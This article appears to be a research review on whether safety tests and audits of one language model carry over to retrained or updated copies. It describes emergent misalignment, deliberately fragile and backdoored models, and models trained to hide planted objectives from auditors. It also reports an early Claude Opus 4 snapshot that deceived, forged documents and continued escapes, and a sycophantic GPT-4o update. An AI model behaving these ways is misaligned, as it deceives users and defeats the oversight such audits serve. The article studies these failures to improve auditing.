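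Measured failure rates also depend heavily on the judge. The average non-refusal rate was 53 per cent with the WildGuard classifier, but a comparison with human labels lowered the estimate to 28 per cent, because WildGuard often counted refusals as compliance. Such errors affect the rate much more than the correlation, which compares how models' rates vary across prompts. After the correction, the averages for the 25 recipes ranged from about 25 to 35 per cent.

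### How many models an evaluator needs

Someone assessing a single released model can estimate its average failure rate on a fixed set of prompts quite precisely. With 20 answers per prompt, random variation in the answers added only about 0.15 percentage points of error to the average, although the classifier's mistakes add more.

A claim about a recipe's average failure rate is harder to support with one model. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other (a standard deviation of 3.5 points by the classifier's labels). In 23 per cent of cases, an evaluator who compared two recipes using one model from each would rank them in the opposite order from a comparison using all six models per recipe.

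Extra pretraining runs reduce the standard error of a recipe's average more than extra post-training seeds do. If an evaluator tests n pretraining runs with k post-training seeds each, the squared standard error is σ_B²/n + σ_P²/(nk), where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs (about 2.7 points) and σ_P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds (about 2.1 points). Raising k shrinks only the second term. Four post-trained models from one pretraining run give a standard error of 2.9 points, while two models from separate runs give 2.4 and three give 2.0.

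Testing one model reveals even less about the recipe when an evaluator wants to know where a model is weakest. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful on one model was also the most successful on another in 67 per cent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs of retrained copies. A developer who trains against the most successful attack on one model may therefore miss the one that works best on the next run's model. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, meaning a fresh search for prompts that make the model misbehave.

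A model's failure pattern can identify the pretraining run it came from. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, the researchers correctly matched one model to the other from the same run by comparing their failure patterns. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough in 98 per cent of attempts. The same method identified the pretraining text of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 attempts. An evaluator might use the failure pattern to check that a deployed model comes from the audited pretraining run, provided the post-training has not changed much.

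### When the safety data change

The recipe as a whole may still have a large influence on the failure pattern, because the 25 recipes differed only in their pretraining text, and a recipe also includes safety training. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues took three of the pretrained models and replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public sources. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558, far below the 0.811 for retrained copies with the same safety data.

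With the new safety data, models from the same pretraining run still correlated 0.178 higher than models from different runs, almost the same difference as before. But replacing the safety examples changed the pattern more than a new pretraining run did. It also became much harder to match models to their runs. Matching on all 3,211 prompts still identified the right run for all twelve models, though by small margins, but matching on fifty prompts did so only 14 per cent of the time.

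Chang and colleagues therefore limit their main comparison to cases where post-training is fixed. An evaluator should not expect a list of successful jailbreaks to carry over to a model with new safety training, even if the developer kept the same pretrained model.

### Fine-tuning with a different seed

Most organisations that adapt a language model fine-tune an existing one on their own data and never do the pretraining themselves. Their retrained copies therefore start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the fine-tuning.

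Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much the results of fine-tuning vary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, from Meta and Mistral, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions left out. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, then scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the score after four passes through the data was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

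That case is the largest spread they found, and some of it may come from chance in generating the answers. When they ran the benchmark five times on a single model, the score also varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run might have led a researcher to a different conclusion. Still, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful for every seed, so a test of one copy would have correctly shown an increase in harm but not given a reliable estimate of its size.

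The variation between seeds can be smaller. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three fine-tuning recipes on a model with eight billion parameters. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the refusal rate on harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Two seeds are too few to show the full range, and a recipe that gives stable results on one measure may not do so on another.

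### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Developers directly train models to refuse harmful requests. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. It is closer to the problem of learned goals than refusal is, because nobody trains for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how regularly fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned. They took 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and fine-tuned one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored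 significantly lower than its secure-code version. They repeated the comparison with a second seed.

Two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned with both seeds. Three more were misaligned with only one seed. Six were not misaligned with either, and the last had results for only one seed, which showed no misalignment. For the three inconsistent models, a tester who ran only one seed would have reached a verdict that depended on which seed it was.

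The inconsistency is partly due to the cutoff for statistical significance. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, had a difference of 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the second was significant, but the first narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051). The two runs may have differed more in the size of the effect than in whether there was one. Two seeds per model are enough to show that a verdict can change with the seed, but too few to estimate the share of seeds that would produce misalignment.

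A remedy chosen on one run can also fail on another. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping the fine-tuning early often prevented the misalignment while preserving most of the skill. For Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently misaligned models, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 by testing the first run, then stopped the second run there too, would have released a misaligned model.

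With some training recipes, the outcome depends much less on the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the same 240 sentences. This is not very surprising, because many of the sentences concern harm and human safety, which the models learned to disregard from the medical data. Still, the result is consistent with the seed mattering most when the training data only weakly favour one outcome.

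Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways, and a single score would miss those differences. They compared different models and datasets, so their result does not measure the effect of a seed.

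The pattern also seems to depend partly on the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow training. From this they could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation across questions in how badly the model later did. This agrees with the jailbreak results, where models from one pretraining run had nearly the same weak points even after separate post-training.

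### From refusals to goals

None of these experiments measured a model's goals. A retrained model may comply with a different set of jailbreaks and still have the same goal as the first model. Two models could also refuse the same requests but have different goals, just as the maze agents reached the same yellow lines in training and then went to different objects.

Goals could vary more or less than refusals between training runs. Refusal training includes many thousands of examples of the desired behaviour, which should push different runs towards the same result. An unwanted goal gets no such deliberate training, so it might vary more. On the other hand, the jailbreaks were chosen to find the limits of what a model refuses, where small differences between runs show up most. A goal that influences much of what a model does could be more stable than the model's answer to an unusual prompt.

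The retrained copies agreed on a lot, which gives some support to the view that training converges. Every run learned to refuse many requests, the failure rates fell within a fairly narrow range, and complete reversals were rare. This is reassuring about dangers that would show in a model's general behaviour, but less so about dangers that appear only in unusual situations, where test results from one copy were least useful for predicting how another would behave.

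It is also unclear whether these findings hold for larger models. The largest models that Chang and colleagues trained have one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Their results across three sizes show no clear trend. On refusals, the difference between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. When the classifier instead judged whether the answers were harmful, the difference grew from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest. Schreiber and Goldstein used much larger models but varied only the fine-tuning, so they could not test the effect of a new pretraining run. A comparable experiment on a frontier model would need at least two complete pretraining runs of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues stopped at one billion parameters largely because repeated runs cost so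 much more beyond that size.

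## Does an audit still hold after the model is updated?

An audit should carry over better to an updated version of the model than to a retrained copy, because the update starts from the weights that the auditor examined. Chang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.984 between post-trained copies of one pretraining run, which supports this. But those copies differed only in the order of their post-training examples, whereas a real update usually brings new data and sometimes new rewards.

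After an update, a developer needs evidence that the unwanted goal is still absent. The law may require a new assessment after some updates, but that is a separate question from whether the old evidence still applies.

### Two models that no test can tell apart

No amount of testing before an update can guarantee how a model will behave afterwards. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* for updates as small as a single training step.

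The definition of static alignment starts with a set O of unwanted pairs, each an input and an output that the model should never give in reply. One pair might be a request for bomb-making instructions and a usable answer. A model is statically aligned if it never responds to an input in O with the output paired with it.

Let V be the data used for an update. In one step of gradient descent, the training algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on V:

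θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

θ stands for the weights, L for the error and α for the step size. Bakman and colleagues call a model robustly aligned for V if it still produces nothing in O after one such step of any size. A step of size zero changes nothing, so a robustly aligned model must also be statically aligned. Requiring this for every step size is strict, but the definition covers only one step, and ordinary fine-tuning takes many.

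For any non-empty O and V, and under some mild technical conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment. A black-box tester chooses inputs and observes outputs but cannot see the weights. The result holds even if the tester can try every possible input, and even if V has nothing to do with O.

Different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. In one copy, both weights are 1. In another, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both copies return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

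Each copy now takes one training step of size 0.1 on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 2. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, each weight changes in proportion to the other. In the first copy, both weights rise to 1.1, and the output for an input of 1 becomes 1.21. In the second copy, w₁ barely changes, but w₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the output becomes about 11. The two copies behaved identically before the step and received the same training, but only the second changed drastically.

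The proof does the same with matrices. It replaces two successive layers, W₁ and W₂, with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but the network now responds differently to training. An overparameterized network has more adjustable weights than it needs to compute its function. If it has many spare hidden units, many entries of A are free, and someone can choose them so that the next training step produces particular unwanted outputs. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of unwanted outputs hidden this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

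The theorem covers only black-box tests run before the update. An auditor can still test the updated version, and an auditor who sees the weights has information that distinguishes the two copies. The proof also shows only that a fragile copy exists, and does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

### Language models that break after one step

Bakman and colleagues then deliberately made fragile versions of two language models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They updated each with one training step on 32 harmless examples and compared it with the ordinary version of the same model. The table gives the share of safe answers to about 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark.

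| Model (Bakman and colleagues) | Before the update | After one step on general instructions | After one step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama, deliberately fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, deliberately fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

A tester who saw only the first column would have preferred the fragile Mistral to the ordinary one. The same happened with other behaviours. Both fragile models revealed no private information before the update and all of it afterwards. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55 to 6 per cent because it began to give dishonest answers.

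This result shows that such fragile models can be built. It does not measure how often models fail after ordinary updates. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces such fragility, but they think milder forms, such as misbehaviour that appears after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. On this benchmark, the ordinary Llama hardly changed, and the ordinary Mistral lost at most about 7 points.

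An auditor could look for this kind of fragility by applying a few trial updates to a copy of the model and retesting it. Training on a second set of general instructions, which the fragile models had not been built around, also broke both. Training on the maths problems mostly did not, so a model that survives one trial update could still break under another.

### What ordinary updates do to refusals

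Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, though by very different amounts. Results for publicly shared fine-tunes are more mixed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight relatives of a small Llama model on a set of public benchmarks. Their safety scores on harmful requests were on average 4.9 points lower than the instruction-trained model's. One relative scored 6.2 points higher, and the worst 17.5 points lower. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety.

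The average loss of 4.9 points includes variants that someone made unsafe on purpose, so it doesn't measure the effect of harmless updates. It also includes the original Llama base model, which scored worst but is not an update, because it never received the instruction training. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, and their result resembles a mild, natural version of the theorem. They made six branches from an early checkpoint of an open language model with one billion parameters, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or text about safety. All six then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing.

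At that point the web branch and the safety branch scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Both then received the same further training on which of two answers people would find more helpful. Averaged over three benchmarks, the web branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. When the further training was instead reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1.

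Neither kind of further training concerned safety, so the lost refusals were a side effect. Tests before the update would not have shown which branch would lose more. The order of the data also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same safety text and web text, the branch that received the safety text last lost far less of its refusal behaviour.

The protection was partly general reluctance, because the safety branch also refused more harmless requests. The protection also shrank when the last 500 million tokens were a smaller share of training. At a checkpoint with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the branches differed by only about half a percentage point. A frontier model would probably need much more data in the final portion to show the same effect.

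Updates meant to repair a model can also leave misbehavior that standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards the models could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the earlier code, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

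They found the same pattern when they mixed the two kinds of data in one training set. When 20 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time if a prompt had this coding format, and less than 0.4 per cent of the time if it did not. An auditor of a repaired model therefore needs to know what went wrong in its earlier training, because that determines which prompts would expose a remaining problem.

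### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers have documented changes of this kind in their own products. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

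Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran new evaluations on it, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The evaluations generally looked good and the users liked it. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

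The new tests were therefore not sensitive enough to detect the problem. The case also shows why a developer cannot approve an update by evaluating each change separately. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

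Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier version. The earlier test results for that version applied again once it was back in use.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

A model can also change between an outside evaluation and its release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test a version saved partway through training. Apollo looked for sabotage and deception, often in scenarios that told the model to pursue a goal no matter what.

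The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the scenario, a tendency that later training reduced. According to Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's test results, the final model behaved roughly like other released models in such scenarios. But Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It based its conclusion on similar scenarios in its own automated audit,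 among other evidence, so nobody can compare the two versions on the same test.

When asked about their goals, some early snapshots named malicious ones, such as ending human civilization, but the final model usually named only harmless ones. However, when a scenario made it appear that the model had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to discourage this and added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. An auditor cannot tell from an early snapshot alone whether a behaviour will persist.

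Anthropic's later reports also draw on several versions. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company tested several snapshots with and without safety training, as well as the final release candidate. In one check, it looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and one without safeguards. It found no explicit sandbagging, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling versions helps to catch problems that arise at any point in training, but only some of those transcripts came from the model that users received.

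Readers of system cards and their addenda have to check which version of a model each result describes. Claude Mythos Preview is a 2026 model that Anthropic decided not to make generally available. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of its system card, the most severe incidents in internal testing all involved earlier versions. For Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update to Opus 4, Anthropic published an addendum with new results on biological, autonomy and cyber risks and referred readers to the original card for the methods.

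### Auditing only the difference

Repeating a full audit after every update is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to examine only what changed. If the old version passed its audit and the update introduces nothing harmful, the new version should also be safe.

This argument assumes that the first audit was right, that an auditor can interpret the change, and that the change does not combine with something dormant in the old version. In the deliberately fragile models, it did combine with something dormant. Their update data were harmless, so checking only those data would not have revealed the problem. Comparing how the two versions process harmful requests probably would have, because their answers differed so much.

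An auditor can compare two versions by recording their internal activity on the same inputs or by subtracting one set of weights from the other. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried using an existing method of each kind to distinguish models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests from models fine-tuned on other data.

Bao and colleagues measured success by the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect method would achieve 1. CANARY, which compares internal activity, achieved between 0.66 and 0.73 across four settings. WeightWatch, which analyses differences in weights, achieved between 0.57 and 0.66. Both did better than guessing, but not nearly well enough to replace an audit. The comparison may understate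 how well they work, because Bao and colleagues adapted WeightWatch to only two types of weight matrix and designed the task around their own method.

### Reading the weight changes

That method, TRACE, examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned version, then compares the difference with the changes produced by fine-tuning the same base model for known purposes.

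To build these references, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of the base model. Some learned to comply with harmful requests, some learned to refuse them, and some learned ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the weight changes gives a harmful reference μ_C and a harmless reference μ_N, in which refusal and ordinary tasks count equally. TRACE then finds the non-negative amounts of each reference that best reproduce the unknown change ΔW:

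ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the best fit uses 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful training examples, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of them were harmful.

Bao and colleagues checked this with 760 fine-tuned versions of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the harmful share of the data from 0 to 100 per cent. The rank correlation between that share and the TRACE score was at least 0.986 for each model. To check that TRACE did more than detect harmful prompts in the data, they trained pairs of models on identical prompts, teaching one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE gave the complying model the higher score with a probability of 0.988. It also worked on training data unlike any in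 the references, and when only 5 per cent of the examples were harmful. The score's rank correlation with jailbreak success ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

TRACE needs relatively few references, about four to eight fine-tuned copies for each purpose, but it can recognise only the kinds of change that its references represent. Bao and colleagues also trained backdoored models that gave toxic answers to prompts containing an odd trigger word and normal answers to other prompts. TRACE scored 0.232 on these models, which is worse than guessing, and 0.721 after they added backdoored models to the references.

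An auditor would therefore have to anticipate the unwanted change and train examples of it. That is feasible for compliance with harmful requests but much harder for a goal that nobody has thought of. TRACE also requires a base model already shown to be trustworthy. Bao and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 32 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on example answers. They left reinforcement learning, through which the maze agents acquired their goals, to future work.

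### Proving that an update is safe

A developer could also limit updates in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the current weights where every setting meets a stated requirement. If an update stays inside that region, the updated model meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced the update.

The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a weight is 2.0 and its limits are 1.8 and 2.3. If training proposes 2.6, the developer sets the weight to 2.3. To certify the box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate the worst output that any combination of weights inside it could produce on each test example. They then enlarge the box as far as the requirement allows, because a larger box lets later training change the weights more.

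The test examples are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a safety margin. If the requirement is a maximum error rate δ, and the auditor accepts at most a probability β of being wrong, the worst-case error measured on N examples must be no higher than δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N). At β = 0.05, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 1.2 with 10,000.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers and to language data. In one experiment, they used existing language models to turn comments into lists of numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to detect hate speech. They certified a region for that classifier and updated it on five other collections of comments. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one. But the updates changed only the classifier's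 weights, not those of the language models.

Extending the method to a whole language model would be difficult. The worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper and wider, and the weights in the early layers contribute most to this pessimism. In a deep network, the certified box may allow those weights almost no change.

The requirement must also be a score on examples from a known distribution. For the maze agent, a developer could use the share of mazes in which it chooses a yellow gem over a red line, provided someone had thought to include gems. The corresponding score for a language model's goals is much less clear.

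## What can an audit show about the goals of one model?

An audit can find a hidden goal in a single model, at least when researchers have planted the goal. When an audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how often the audit misses goals of that kind and how common the goal is among the models that the recipe could have produced. Nobody can learn either number from the audited model alone.

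### A model with a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that several later studies build on. One group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective, and four other teams then tried to work out what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents described them as scoring well, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

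At first the model admitted this when asked, which would have made the investigation too easy, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour. They did this partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

All four teams could study the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. The teams first carried out an open-ended investigation. The organisers then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked each team to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

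The teams chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviours, such as including chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked it to rate its own character, its score for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the start of its answer to look like part of some private notes, and the model's continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models. Some teams used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept.

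Three teams found the objective, but the team without training data did not. The successful teams all found the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by looking for features that activated when a prompt mentioned an AI with worrying behaviours.

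Anthropic also ran an ordinary text search of the training data with the same prompt, and it found the documents just as well, so this result doesn't show an advantage for interpretability. The autoencoder did better on the harder question of why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for the recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

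When a goal arises from underspecification, the training data may contain no such documents. The maze agent's training data contained yellow lines but no description of an agent that seeks yellow. Anthropic also warns that auditors of real models can't count on finding a small set of documents that explains the problem.

Four teams and one model are also too few to give a success rate, but automated auditors can repeat the exercise many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42 per cent.

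### The same goal in another model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used the original documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Two questioning techniques that had sometimes worked on Claude had success rates close to zero on the new model. Auditors can make a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which had revealed something about the reward models' mistakes in 1.2 per cent of Claude's samples. They can also ask it to continue a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits, which had worked in 11.4 per cent. The base model and the training method had both changed, so either could explain the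 drop, but an auditor who relied on the earlier rates would have been misled about a model with the same goal.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. These behaviours are narrower than the objective in the original game, and some are closer to habits than goals.

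The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many text openings, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well overall, and one made the results worse. It pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, but models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator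 followed false leads.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models taught the behaviour through documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on models taught through conversations and given the stronger training. The best tool overall reached 86.6 per cent on the first group, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second.

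Detection also depended on the behaviour. Plain chat exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

These rates can change as auditing tools improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved version of the honesty tool that found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. That test used the models taught through documents, which were already easier to audit.

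### Goals that nobody planted

An audit's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that has the unwanted goal. The only practical way to measure it is to audit models known to have the goal, as *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes, which in practice means models in which someone planted it. If changing how the same behaviour is planted can more than halve an auditor's success, a sensitivity measured on planted goals may be badly wrong for a goal that arose by accident.

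Part of the difference might come from how strongly each model shows the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation by adjusting the training until models with the same hidden behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried several interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

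Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned it by imitating one of them. Mixing the behaviour into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, also tended to make it harder to find.

The seed seemed to matter much less. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training for one behaviour with the data in three different orders, and the results hardly changed. If that holds more widely, an audit's sensitivity depends mostly on the recipe, and the sensitivity measured on some runs would be roughly right for others. But the tools were poor at finding that behaviour, so the results had little room to vary, and the researchers had deliberately trained every run to have it.

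Accidental goals may be harder or easier to find than goals deliberately trained into test models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training makes their models easier to audit. But training a model on one odd behaviour can also damage its general abilities, which may make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 test models by a gentler method. One common tool's ability to expose the hidden rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

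Lie detectors have similar problems. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe (a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity) can be nearly perfect on one kind of data and worse than guessing on another. The paper also cites a finding that many models trained to lie do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. When researchers built models that verifiably held the belief they denied, several kinds of detector got much worse, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well.

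### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a training recipe gives 10 per cent of its models an unwanted goal, and that an audit flags 80 per cent of the models with the goal (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of those without it (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the goal, and the audit misses 20 of them. The other 900 are clean, and the audit passes 855. A model that passes therefore still has a 2.3 per cent chance of having the goal (20 out of 875).

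If 500 of the recipe's 1,000 models have the goal, the audit misses 100 of them and passes 475 of the 500 clean ones. A model that passes then has a 17 per cent chance of having the goal. The remaining risk is more than seven times as high, even though the auditor did the same work and got the same result.

In general, if p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model which passes has the goal is

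p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With f at 5 per cent, this gives the following chances.

| Base rate | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 46% | 34% | 17% | 1.0% |

An audit with a sensitivity of 20 per cent, close to the investigator's success on the hardest AuditBench models, barely changes the starting figure, which is based on what was already known about the recipe. With a sensitivity of 99 per cent, a model that passes is fairly safe even if it came from a bad recipe. An audit that good could largely make up for not knowing how good the recipe is, but no result on planted goals comes near 99 per cent across different kinds of training.

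The base rate also affects how likely a flagged model is to have the goal. With the 80 per cent audit, about 14 per cent of flagged models have the goal if the base rate is 1 per cent, and about 94 per cent do if it is 50 per cent. A developer who knows nothing about the recipe can't tell whether to discard a flagged model or question the audit.

False-alarm rates are harder to find than success rates, partly because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included clean models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate either rate well.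 An audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5 per cent of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78 per cent of harmless models would still pass two out of two 5 per cent of the time.

The formula also treats the goal as something that a model either has or lacks. An auditor who infers goals from behaviour will usually find that several fit. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a probability for each of many scoring rules that a model might be following, and updates the probabilities as more of the model's answers come in. It tests this method on small language models trained to avoid toxic text, whose true rule was already known. When many rules remain plausible, the auditor learns not to trust any single one.

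### Keeping the seed that passes

A developer whose model fails an audit can train another with a new seed and try again. This can be harmless, even though it sounds like cheating.

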